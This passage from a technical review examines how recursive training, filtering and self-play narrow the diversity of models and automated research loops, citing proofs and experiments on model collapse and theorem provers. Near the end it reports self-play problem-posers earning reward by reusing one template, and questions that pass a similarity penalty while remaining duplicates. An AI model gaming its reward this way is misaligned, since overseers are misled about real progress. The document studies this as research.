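The same study describes a way to predict such losses without running the whole loop. The researchers trained many models for one round from different starting mixtures, then combined the results to calculate the probability that typical examples of a rare category would fall below half their original share after six rounds. For nine of ten simple two-dimensional generators, the forecast's average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, it was 16 points, because that model's response to its training data changed from round to round. The response of a proposer under continuous reinforcement learning may well change in this way too, so the method could be less accurate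 for it.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

The main objection to the more alarming results is that they rest on the assumption that new data replace the old. The mathematical analysis by Shumailov and colleagues uses only the newest model's output at each step, but older data remain on the internet after a laboratory trains a new model.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how much this assumption matters. They trained successive language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, starting from a dataset of simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose over the generations when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

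Keeping the old data helped by more than just making the dataset larger. When the researchers replaced the data but made each new artificial dataset as large as the accumulated one, the error still rose, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. After *n* rounds of replacement, the expected squared error is *n* times that of the first model. With accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. The data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the pool, so their noise adds 1/*i*² times the first model's error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6.

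The same reasoning applies to research directions. If a loop keeps all its accepted ideas, adds 100 per round and trains each new proposer on the whole collection, drift after the first batch will remove less than 1 percent of the expected diversity, no matter how long the loop runs. But a direction with a 1 percent share still has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the first batch, in which case accumulation cannot preserve it.

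There is also some evidence that accumulation protects average performance better than it protects rare details. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, replacement eventually produced only one type of face. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures. Quality declined even when they kept all the earlier images, and also when 90 percent of the images in each round were real. The setting that controls how strictly the generator follows its prompt had the biggest influence, which suggests that much of the damage came from a consistent bias in the generated images. Keeping old data protects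 well against chance losses, but less well against a bias that recurs in every round.

A loop that discards its old data could try to preserve diversity by accepting more ideas each round. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, showed that when a model repeatedly estimates the variance of a bell curve from its own samples, diversity vanishes with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed. To prevent collapse, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. A research loop would soon need far more experiments or reviews per round, because every accepted idea needs at least one.

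### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some describe a rise in the model's overall error, which may be slight, catastrophic or unlimited. Others describe changes in its output, such as less variety, missing rare cases or invented data. Another describes a change in how much the model benefits from more data.

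Researchers using these definitions have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The group that ran the experiment called the increase collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that collapse had been avoided because the error levelled off.

A proof of one kind of collapse may also be little evidence of another. If a model repeatedly fits a bell curve to its own samples, the curve becomes narrower and its centre drifts away from the true value. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the drifting centre, not from the loss of rare cases that happens at the same time.

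Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models trained on the web will avoid a catastrophic rise in error, because real text remains available and datasets keep growing. They calculate that, with a quadrillion tokens of text, drift would take trillions of model generations to become noticeable. But in a research loop with 100 accepted ideas, the same process halves diversity in 69 rounds if nothing is kept from earlier rounds. Even for the web, Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare data to be lost, though they cannot say how much or how quickly.

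The definition of collapse relevant to research diversity is the disappearance of rare cases. Most results in favour of accumulating data measure average error, which a rare direction hardly affects. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting the other definitions to how data are kept. The evidence that collapse is avoidable is therefore strong for average error but much weaker for rare cases.

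### Which assumption fits a research loop

Neither accumulation nor replacement describes every research loop. A loop that fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on every idea accepted so far is a clear case of accumulation. Reinforcement learning is closer to replacement, because it usually trains on newly sampled attempts and then discards them. But each round starts from the previous round's weights and changes them only a little.

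Riis's model can represent this intermediate case if each new batch determines a fraction α of the next mix and the rest carries over unchanged. The random change in each direction's share is then α times as large as under full replacement, and diversity is multiplied by 1 − α²/*M* each round. With *M* = 100 accepted ideas and α = 0.1, diversity takes about 6,900 rounds to halve, compared with 69 under full replacement. Nobody seems to have measured α for a research loop, and it would depend on the learning rate and other training settings.

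These formulas give a rough idea of how much chance contributed to the narrowing in the recipe experiment by Si and colleagues. If each batch of 128 ideas had fully determined the next mix, drift would have removed about 41 percent of the diversity over 68 rounds. The weights changed gradually, so drift probably removed much less. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why two ideas came to make up 119 of the 128 proposals.

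Schaeffer and colleagues describe a third arrangement, in which all data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample. Error appears to stabilize in this case, although they knew of no proof. Loops that keep an archive but show the proposer only part of it resemble this arrangement. A rare idea stays in the archive of such a loop but may seldom be shown to the proposer.

Drift cannot build up in the proposer's weights if they never change. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that, in a network of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on artificial data without collapsing if the data come only from stable sources. A proposer with fixed weights is a stable source in this sense, although its prompts can still narrow what it proposes.

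The published literature is the closest match to accumulation, because old papers remain available and people keep writing new ones. It is also so large that random drift should be very slow, at least for directions with more than a few papers.

The usual remedy for collapse, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to keep real human data in the training set. In the experiments on accumulation, the original data were generally much richer than anything the later models wrote. A research loop often starts with the proposer's own ideas, so keeping every accepted idea preserves a range that may have been narrow from the start. The accepted ideas have also been filtered, and when a filter accepts some directions more often than others, each direction's share no longer stays constant on average.

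## How repeated selection concentrates the mix of ideas

Unlike random drift, a filter usually favours some research directions over others, and it tends to favour the same ones in every round. The third premise is that these small preferences compound until a few directions dominate, even if the filter makes no mistakes. The mathematics supports this as long as acceptance rates continue to differ between directions. Original data can limit the effect, and errors in the filter can change which directions survive.

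### A constant difference in acceptance rates

Suppose that the filter accepts a fraction *a*ᵢ of the ideas in direction *i*, and that this fraction never changes. If the direction has share *p*ᵢ of the proposals, its share of the accepted ideas is

new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

A proposer that exactly reproduces the accepted mix starts the next round with these shares, and the filter multiplies them by the same rates again. The denominator is the same for every direction, so after *t* rounds each share is proportional to

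*p*ᵢ(0) × *a*ᵢᵗ

If two directions start out equally common and have acceptance rates of 60 and 50 percent, the ratio of their shares grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. After ten rounds the ratio is about 6.2, so the shares are 86 and 14 percent. After twenty it is about 38, and the shares are 97.5 and 2.5 percent. Half of the ideas in the second direction would still be accepted, but the proposer now rarely generates any.

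Acceptance rates of 6 and 5 percent would give the same result, because only the ratio matters. But a stricter filter often increases the ratio. Suppose the scores in both directions follow bell curves of equal width, and one direction's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. A pass mark at the weaker direction's average accepts 60 percent of the stronger direction's ideas and 50 percent of the weaker's. If the pass mark rises by two standard deviations, those rates fall to 4.0 and 2.3 percent, and the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.76. After ten rounds, the weaker direction then makes up about 0.35 percent of proposals instead of 14 percent. A loop that keeps only its best ideas will therefore concentrate on the stronger direction much faster than one that keeps everything above average.

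Gradual retraining slows selection less than it slows drift. If each batch determines only a tenth of the next mix, drift takes a hundred times as long to halve diversity. The two example directions still reach 86 and 14 percent in a little over 100 rounds, about ten times as long as before. So selection is more likely than drift to explain the narrowing in the recipe experiment by Si and colleagues. If the two ideas that dominated its last batch were the same two that stood out in its first, their odds against everything else grew about twentyfold in 68 rounds, which requires an advantage of only 4.5 percent per round.

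Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule under idealized conditions. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly over training. By this argument, maximizing average reward is enough to cause the loss of variety that researchers often blame on too little exploration.

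The assumption that acceptance rates stay constant may not hold. If a filter accepts only improvements on the best result so far, a popular direction may run out of improvements. Its acceptance rate then falls, and concentration stops once that rate is no higher than those of other directions. Whether this happens depends on how the loop scores repetition. In the recipe experiment, the reward depended only on how well the trained model predicted text, so proposing a successful change again received the same reward as proposing it the first time.

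### Choosing the best of several candidates

Some filters compare candidates with one another instead of applying a fixed pass mark. For example, the image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures per request and lets them pick one to enlarge, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when each new model learns from choices like these.

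In this model, the generator produces *K* candidates, each with a reward *r* measuring how much the user likes it. The user picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^*r*, so the best one usually wins. The next generator exactly reproduces the distribution of winners.

With small *K*, selection is weak because many of the comparisons are between candidates of the same kind. Suppose that two directions are equally common and that e^*r* is 1.2 for one and 1 for the other. If the user chooses between two candidates, only half of the pairs contain one from each direction, and the better direction's share rises from 50 to 52.3 percent. As *K* grows, the candidates become a more accurate sample of the whole mix, and the update approaches

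new *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × e^*r*(*x*) / (average of e^*r*)

The better direction's share then rises to 54.5 percent, the same as acceptance rates of 60 and 50 percent would produce. The acceptance-rate rule still applies, with e^*r* in place of *a*ᵢ.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^*r* rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The loop therefore improves fastest when its candidates differ a lot in quality, and stops only when they all score the same. Since the average can't exceed the maximum, the variance must eventually fall to zero. The average also rises when the people choosing have different tastes, according to *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025).

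More than one kind of output can remain even as the variance in reward vanishes, because different outputs can have equal rewards. But any output that scores below the maximum disappears in the long run, however small the difference. If the original generator gave the best-scoring outputs some probability, the loop converges to those outputs alone.

Repeated selection is mathematically related to reinforcement learning, where developers often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original distribution *p*₀. The distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For a penalty of strength β, the best achievable distribution is proportional to *p*₀ × e^(*r*/β). After *t* rounds of selection with large *K*, the distribution is proportional to *p*₀ × e^(*tr*). The two are equal when β = 1/*t*, so running the loop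 for more rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

A fixed penalty eventually stops the concentration, but possibly very late. If two directions start out equally common and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the second ends up with 27 percent of the proposals at a penalty weight of β = 0.1, and less than 0.005 percent at β = 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also concludes that, under common settings such as a weak penalty, the distribution that maximizes the training objective is already concentrated.

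Ferbach and colleagues also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and used a reward to select 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and their shares became steadily more unequal. Using experiments to filter research ideas could similarly favour some research directions if their gains are easier to detect.

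### Directions that tie for best

In this idealized limit, directions with equal rewards keep their relative shares. If two of them start at 30 percent and 3 percent, their ratio is still ten to one after all the other directions have disappeared. Selection alone never removes the smaller one, so its loss would require random drift.

Ties are common when the filter only passes or fails ideas, because every idea that passes has the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, as the KL penalty approaches zero, the best achievable distribution approaches one that contains only passing outputs. The forecast for the directions with acceptance rates of 60 and 50 percent is then much milder. If the proposer learns exactly which ideas pass and repeats only those, every later proposal is accepted, and the shares stay at 54.5 and 45.5 percent.

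The two forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about what the proposer learns. The acceptance-rate rule assumes that the proposer keeps writing new ideas in each direction but gets no better at telling which will be accepted. The milder forecast assumes that it learns this perfectly but never proposes anything new. A real research loop should fall somewhere in between. As the proposer gets better at picking good ideas within each direction, there is less reason for one direction to displace another.

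Training algorithms may also treat ties differently. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, compared three methods on equally correct solutions to a problem:

- STaR fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. In their analysis, a small initial lead grows until a single solution dominates.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, scores each attempt relative to others on the same problem. It leaves the relative shares unchanged, apart from random drift.
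- DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and it pushes the shares of correct solutions towards equality.

The result for STaR conflicts with that of Ferbach and colleagues, whose model also trains on accepted outputs but keeps equally accepted outputs in the same proportions relative to each other. They assume that training reproduces the accepted mix exactly, whereas Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that a solution's advantage grows with its share.

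There is a similar disagreement about GRPO. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the most common correct approach eventually replaces all the others, even with a perfect filter. In the paper's model, each approach has one adjustable number that sets its probability. Every accepted attempt raises that number, so an approach that appears more often gets a larger boost. When Rad, Filom and colleagues added a penalty for moving far from the current model in a single step, this advantage disappeared and equally common approaches stayed equally common.

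Neither analysis captures how a language model learns, since training on one idea also changes the probability of related ideas. But in both, GRPO does nothing to protect a rare direction. At best, the direction keeps its share on average but can still lose it by chance. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this to drawing a ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour.

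### The floor set by original data

Mixing original data into every round puts a lower limit on how far a direction can fall. If a fraction *f* of the training data is original and the rest has passed the filter, then

new *p*ᵢ = *f* × (original share) + (1 − *f*) × (share among accepted ideas)

The second term can't be negative, so the new share is at least *f* times the original share. If half the data is original, a direction that began at 1 percent can't fall below 0.5 percent, even if the filter rejects every idea in it.

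When the filter only mildly favors one direction, the other direction's share settles well above this floor. If half the data is original and the filter accepts 60 percent of ideas in one direction and 50 percent in the other, their shares settle at 54.5 and 45.5 percent instead of continuing towards 100 and 0. If 10 percent of the data is original, they settle at about 77 and 23 percent.

The drawback is that much of the training goes to unselected ideas, but Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward stays above its starting level. In their CIFAR-10 test, they used classifier confidence as the reward, and two-thirds of each round's data was real. The ten classes remained about equally common, while the average reward rose for a time and then levelled off.

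The proof holds whether the original data come from people or are samples saved from the model before the loop began. A research laboratory could therefore get the floor easily, but it would preserve only the proposer's starting range, and a small batch of samples could miss a very rare direction by chance.

Keeping every accepted idea from earlier rounds nearly stops random drift but only slows selection. If all batches are the same size, the original batch makes up half of the collection after one round but only about 1 percent after 100. In the example with acceptance rates of 60 and 50 percent, the shares reach about 68 and 32 percent after 100 rounds and 76 and 24 after 1,000.

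### Filters with random errors

So far we have assumed that the filter makes no mistakes. A false positive is a bad idea that it accepts, and a false negative is a good idea that it rejects. What counts as a mistake depends on the filter's purpose. For example, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the goal is to reward valid reasoning.

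In a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues, random errors in a filter only slow training, as long as the filter accepts a larger share of good solutions than of bad ones. Training still eventually eliminates the bad solutions. If the good share minus the bad share is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect filter. They tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

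Real errors are less evenly spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the tests for 250 programming tasks and found that repairing the tests for 18 of them would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded answers. Training with the faulty tests still didn't make wrong answers more common in any of three model families, which is good evidence that a filter can be useful even if it accepts some wrong answers. The result is less informative about diversity, because a research loop loses a direction when the filter rejects good ideas in that direction, and these wrong rejections may also cluster.

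### Filters with blind spots

A filter that compares ideas with known good examples can reject good ideas because they are unfamiliar. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* for institutions such as hospitals, which may hold only a small, unrepresentative part of the relevant data.

The proof treats the model as a bell curve in several dimensions. In each round, the model generates samples, the filter keeps the fixed fraction closest to a target, and the next model fits a new curve to everything kept so far. Accumulating data this way prevents collapse when there is no filter, but with the filter, the centre moves to the target and the spread shrinks to zero, rapidly at first and then as a power of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the model starts close enough to the target for the filter to keep moving it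 closer.

Qiao and colleagues then retrained image generators for ten rounds, using real images divided very unevenly among ten parties. They measured variety by recall, which is how much of the range of real images the generated ones cover. On CIFAR-10, picking images at random gave a recall of 0.48, while three standard selection methods gave between 0.35 and 0.47. But on photographs of faces, the same methods gave between 0.46 and 0.51, and random picking only 0.28. They suggest that faces are similar enough for even a skewed reference to be useful. Research directions differ in more basic ways than faces do, so the CIFAR-10 result is probably the closer comparison.

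Another possibility is that the filter relies on a mistaken estimate of what is true. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case using linear regression. The filter accepts a data point only if it lies close enough to what the filter's estimate of the true relationship predicts. The model generates data and is then fitted to the accepted points. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the model converges to the filter's estimate, even when the original data would have given a better one. A stricter filter speeds up convergence but doesn't change the end point.

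Filtering also removes noise, so with a slightly biased filter the model first becomes more accurate, then levels off or gets worse as the bias begins to dominate. A team that watched only the first rounds would have good reason to think the loop was working.

Yi and colleagues found similar early gains in a generator of handwritten digits that began with 500 real images. After 40 rounds with a filter trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's quality was close to that of one trained on all 60,000. With weaker filters, the gains stopped early or reversed. The filter chose the best tenth of the images for each digit separately, because the easy digits would otherwise have crowded out the rest. Even then, it disproportionately rejected the kinds of image that were harder to generate.

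The theorem doesn't apply directly to research, because linear regression has one correct answer and research has no single correct mix of directions. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may not have one correct answer either. The theorem still suggests that a long-running loop will come to reflect what its filter selects for more than its original data. This also applies when the filter is a human reviewer, since reviewers often favour ideas like their own.

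### Ideas that are slow to pay off or hard to test

A filter that never accepts a bad idea can still drive out the research direction with more good ideas if those ideas are harder to test. Suppose that 60 percent of the ideas in one direction are good, but the test misses a third of them, perhaps because the effect is small or the code often crashes. The filter then accepts 40 percent of the ideas in that direction. In a second, easier direction, 50 percent are good and the test recognizes them all. Each round of selection therefore shrinks the first direction by a fifth relative to the second. If the two start with equal shares, the first falls to about 10 percent of the mix after ten rounds and 1 percent after twenty.

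Ideas whose benefits appear late can disappear much faster. For example, one type of change to a training recipe might help in long runs but rarely in the first 25 minutes. If 5 percent of the ideas in this direction pass a short test, compared with 50 percent in another, the first direction's share falls from one half to about 9 percent after one round, 1 percent after two and 0.1 percent after three.

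Switching to a better test doesn't quickly undo the loss. If a longer run accepts 60 percent of the slow ideas and 50 percent of the others, the slow ideas need about 38 rounds to recover from 0.1 percent to half of the proposals. While their share is still 0.1 percent, a batch of 100 ideas also has a 90 percent chance of including no slow ideas for the better test to accept.

A quick screen before the main experiment can have the same effect. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied a statistical version, in which a first step ranks thousands of variables and discards most of them before anyone fits the final model. One test used 71 observations, each with 4,088 gene-activity measurements, and each generation's model supplied the labels for the next. The screen increasingly picked different genes from those it would have picked with real labels.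 Predictions got worse even when the researchers fitted the final model to real labels, because it could no longer use the discarded genes. A research loop runs a similar risk if a model judge decides which ideas deserve an experiment, because accurate experiments can't make up for good ideas the judge has already discarded.

Using two filters that favour different ideas may prevent one kind of idea from taking over. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that picks one of two reward functions at random for each selection. If the outputs that score best on one reward score poorly on the other, both groups survive, and each group's share approaches the share of selections that use the reward favouring it. A loop that applied a long test to a quarter of its selections could therefore keep about a quarter of its proposals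 in slow directions. However, the two groups must not overlap, and under the conditions of the proof, outputs that score near the top on neither reward still disappear.

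## What happens when models are retrained against a reliable test

In theory, selection concentrates a model's output even when the filter makes no mistakes. Mathematical proof is a good place to test this, and most of the experiments use Lean, a language for writing proofs with a built-in checker. Lean does not accept false proofs, so if a model's output narrows during training against it, the cause is not wrong answers that passed the check.

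Narrowing is common but not universal in these experiments. It depends on the training method and is worse when the model also chooses the problems. In the main experiment that retrained a model on the results of research, the average idea improved but the best one did not.

### One attempt and many attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. If each independent attempt at problem *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, then

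pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 30 percent, and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. After training, it solves five of the problems every time and never solves the other five. Its pass@1 has risen and its pass@10 has fallen, both to 50 percent.

This can happen when a model settles on one approach to each problem. If that approach fails, further attempts fail too. Pass@k often matters more than pass@1 in research, where a laboratory can try many ideas and may need only one to work. But pass@k measures diversity only indirectly, because ten attempts can follow ten different approaches and all fail, and a model with a single reliable approach can have a high pass@k.

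### Two ways to train on shorter proofs

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared two training methods that used the same checker. The task was to shorten a Lean proof while keeping it valid. Training started with a 7-billion-parameter model and 145,000 proofs written by another model.

In the first method, expert iteration, the model wrote four shorter versions of each proof, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the shortest valid version if it was at least 20 percent shorter than the original. The next round started from the shortened proofs. The second method replaced the third round of expert iteration with reinforcement learning, in which the reward for a valid proof was the fraction by which it had shrunk.

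The table shows the average percentage reduction in proof length for one attempt and for the best of 32 attempts. The miniF2F proofs are mostly of school-level competition problems. The PutnamBench proofs are of problems from a university competition and are over four times as long.

| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
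| None of either kind | 17.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |

Expert iteration improved both the single attempt and the best of 32 in every round. Reinforcement learning improved the single attempt much more, but it added almost nothing to the best of 32 on miniF2F. On PutnamBench, it reversed most of the gain from the first two rounds. The practical downside on miniF2F was tiny, since the best proofs averaged 152 tokens after reinforcement learning and 153 after expert iteration.

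Both cases used the same filter, so the filter can't explain the difference. The result also conflicts with the analysis by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in which fine-tuning on correct solutions concentrates the model's output on fewer of them, while GRPO leaves their shares unchanged. Three rounds of fine-tuning may be too few for that concentration to appear.

### A prover that stopped finding new proofs

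Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, looked for narrowing in an already trained model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL. The model proved 38 of 244 miniF2F theorems with 16 attempts at each, and 42 with either 32 or 64 attempts.

Burton then gave the model a different opening for each attempt, usually a common tactic (a Lean command that carries out a proof step). With these openings, the model proved 55 theorems in 16 attempts and 60 in 64. Rewording the instructions instead left the total at 38, and adding irrelevant comments reduced it to 25, so varying the prompt was not enough by itself. Almost all the extra theorems were ones that other provers usually prove. The model could prove them too, but its ordinary attempts kept failing to find an opening that worked.

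It is less clear that reinforcement learning caused this. Burton blames reinforcement learning because the original base model proved no theorems, so there was nothing to collapse before training. However, the developers had fine-tuned the model on existing proofs before they used reinforcement learning. Kim and Yun (2026) list results for that intermediate version in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. It proved 46.2 percent of miniF2F theorems with 32 attempts and 47.5 percent with 64. After reinforcement learning, these figures rose slightly to 48.0 and 48.8 percent.

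By comparison, Burton's version of the same model proved only 17 percent with 32 attempts. Something in that set-up probably held the model back and may partly explain the complete plateau. The other figures do show a milder plateau, since doubling the attempts from 32 to 64 added less than one percentage point.

Kim and Yun also trained models themselves, using Lean's feedback on each tactic as well as on the whole proof. A prover called STP-Lean then proved 57.1 percent of miniF2F theorems with 32 attempts, up from 55.9 percent, and 59.2 percent with 64 attempts, up from 56.7 percent. On a second test set, its result with 64 attempts hardly changed. The model's output ended up with lower entropy than training on whole-proof results alone produced, so a more predictable model does not necessarily solve fewer problems.

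They argue that this was not mode collapse (convergence on a few kinds of output) because the average proof length stayed the same. But proofs of the same length can all use one method, so the improvement with 64 attempts is better evidence against mode collapse.

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

Some researchers think retraining a model against a reliable test mostly makes it more likely to give answers it could already reach. Burton summarizes two 2025 papers that support this view. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics and coding when both get enough attempts at each problem. Wu and colleagues argued that a model can lose more correct solutions in training than it gains.

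One objection is that these tests check a final answer or run some code, so over hundreds of attempts a base model may reach the right number by luck or faulty reasoning, which would inflate its pass@k. Luck helps much less with a formal proof, because every step has to be valid.

The best evidence here for new abilities comes from Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover for 200 rounds on 3,323 Lean problems and on easier problems that another copy of the model invented. By the end, the prover had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model could solve in four attempts per problem.

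That comparison favors the small model, which had eight attempts at each problem in every round, or about 1,600 in total. In a fairer comparison, using the same small model, the new method beat both ordinary reinforcement learning and repeated sampling. Bailey and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that it would eventually solve 7 percent more problems than reinforcement learning alone.

The disagreement over whether training creates new abilities depends partly on how many attempts count. Suppose training raises the chance of finding a proof on each attempt from one in a million to one in ten. In one sense, training has only improved an existing ability, because the original model could already produce the proof. But in 100 attempts, the original model would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. A laboratory limited to 100 attempts would therefore see a new ability in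 the trained model, which would almost certainly succeed.

Training can also add some abilities while removing others, and the algorithm affects how much is gained and lost. Bailey and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning methods using the same problems and the same checker. With the worst method, the model's output lost most of its entropy. The best method trained the model only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

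### When accuracy itself falls

Narrowing usually lowers pass@k, but Huang, Xu and Li (2026) describe a more serious failure in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They used five versions of reinforcement learning to train small language models on problems with checkable answers. Under every version, accuracy on the 2026 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose for a time and then dropped abruptly.

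They attribute this to the loss of strategies. They define two attempts as using the same strategy if training on one also strengthens the other, and if both respond similarly to training on anything else. When they grouped solutions to mathematics problems this way, the groups corresponded to methods that people would recognize as different.

The explanation combines two theorems. The first is that, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100 percent, training is very likely to concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. The second is that high accuracy on a varied set of problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. Training therefore keeps removing strategies until too few remain, and accuracy falls. By a third theorem, a penalty for moving away from the original model can't prevent this if the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough.

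The first theorem is stronger than the earlier results on GRPO, in at least one of which equally good solutions end up with equal shares. It relies on assumptions about the learning rate and the length of solutions, and it is hard to tell how well real training satisfies them. The experiments give the theorem some support. Accuracy held up when the researchers stopped any one strategy from growing faster than the others, while suggesting several strategies in the prompt helped little.

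Accuracy also did not collapse on a science test with four answer choices per question. This is consistent with the theory, because its minimum number of strategies applies only when the possible answers are varied. If the theory is right, a loop's average score could keep rising for some time while the loop loses strategies it will need later.

### Why posing problems is harder to protect

People supplied most of the problems in these experiments, but a research loop has to choose its own questions. The closest parallel is self-play, in which one copy of a model poses problems, another tries to solve them, and both learn from the results.

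Since a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving, most self-play systems reward the problem-poser according to how often the solver succeeds, with the highest reward for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. The problem-poser can earn high rewards for a long time by reusing a single template with different numbers. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that this is why self-play has worked better in games, where the rules determine who won, than on questions in ordinary language, which have no comparable check. In the paper's experiments, the problem-poser settled on a few templates early in training.

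The difficulty persists in formal mathematics. In STP (Dong and Ma, 2025), a conjecturer writes new theorems for a prover. Chen and Li (2026) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that conjecturers in such systems tend to produce theorems that are artificially complex and not fundamental.

Such theorems can still be useful for training. Kim and Yun fine-tuned the intermediate version of DeepSeek's prover on 500,000 examples from STP, and its miniF2F score with 64 attempts rose from 47.5 to 57.2 percent. The gain with 32 attempts was slightly smaller, so there is no sign that the prover became narrower.

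Chen and Li also prove that self-play can keep expanding. They treat theorems as points in a network, with related theorems linked. If the network is well connected and the conjecturer moves through it by a suitable random walk, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially. But a conjecturer that learns from rewards returns to whatever was rewarded before, so it does not move at random.

Bailey and colleagues found that in a long training run without extra guidance, more than 80 percent of the invented problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B". The problems also became long and convoluted. They met the target for difficulty but did little to help the solver with the original problems.

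To prevent this, the researchers asked for each new problem to resemble a particular unsolved one, and had a third copy of the model score it for relevance and clarity. When they removed either measure, the problems degenerated again. Leaving the conjecturer untrained didn't work well either, because the solver soon mastered every problem the conjecturer proposed.

The third copy's standard for a good problem came from the researchers, who read problems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and revised the scoring instructions until problems with those flaws received low marks. Much of the protection therefore came from human judgement outside the loop.

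### Questions that look different but are not

R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, tries to prevent repetition by penalizing similarly worded questions. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that the penalty fell during training, as if the questions were becoming more varied. But they also had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71 to 84 percent.

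They call this a "diversity illusion" and give two reasons for it. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the problem-poser can return to questions from earlier rounds. It also compares words, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels even if the solution is the same.

The growing stock of earlier questions can't be the main cause of the rise in the duplicate rate, because the rate fell from 59 to 53 percent in a version that penalized similar solution methods across all rounds.

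R-Zero's gains didn't last. A 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 percent to 49.1 percent after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 percent after five. The decline was smaller in a model twice the size.

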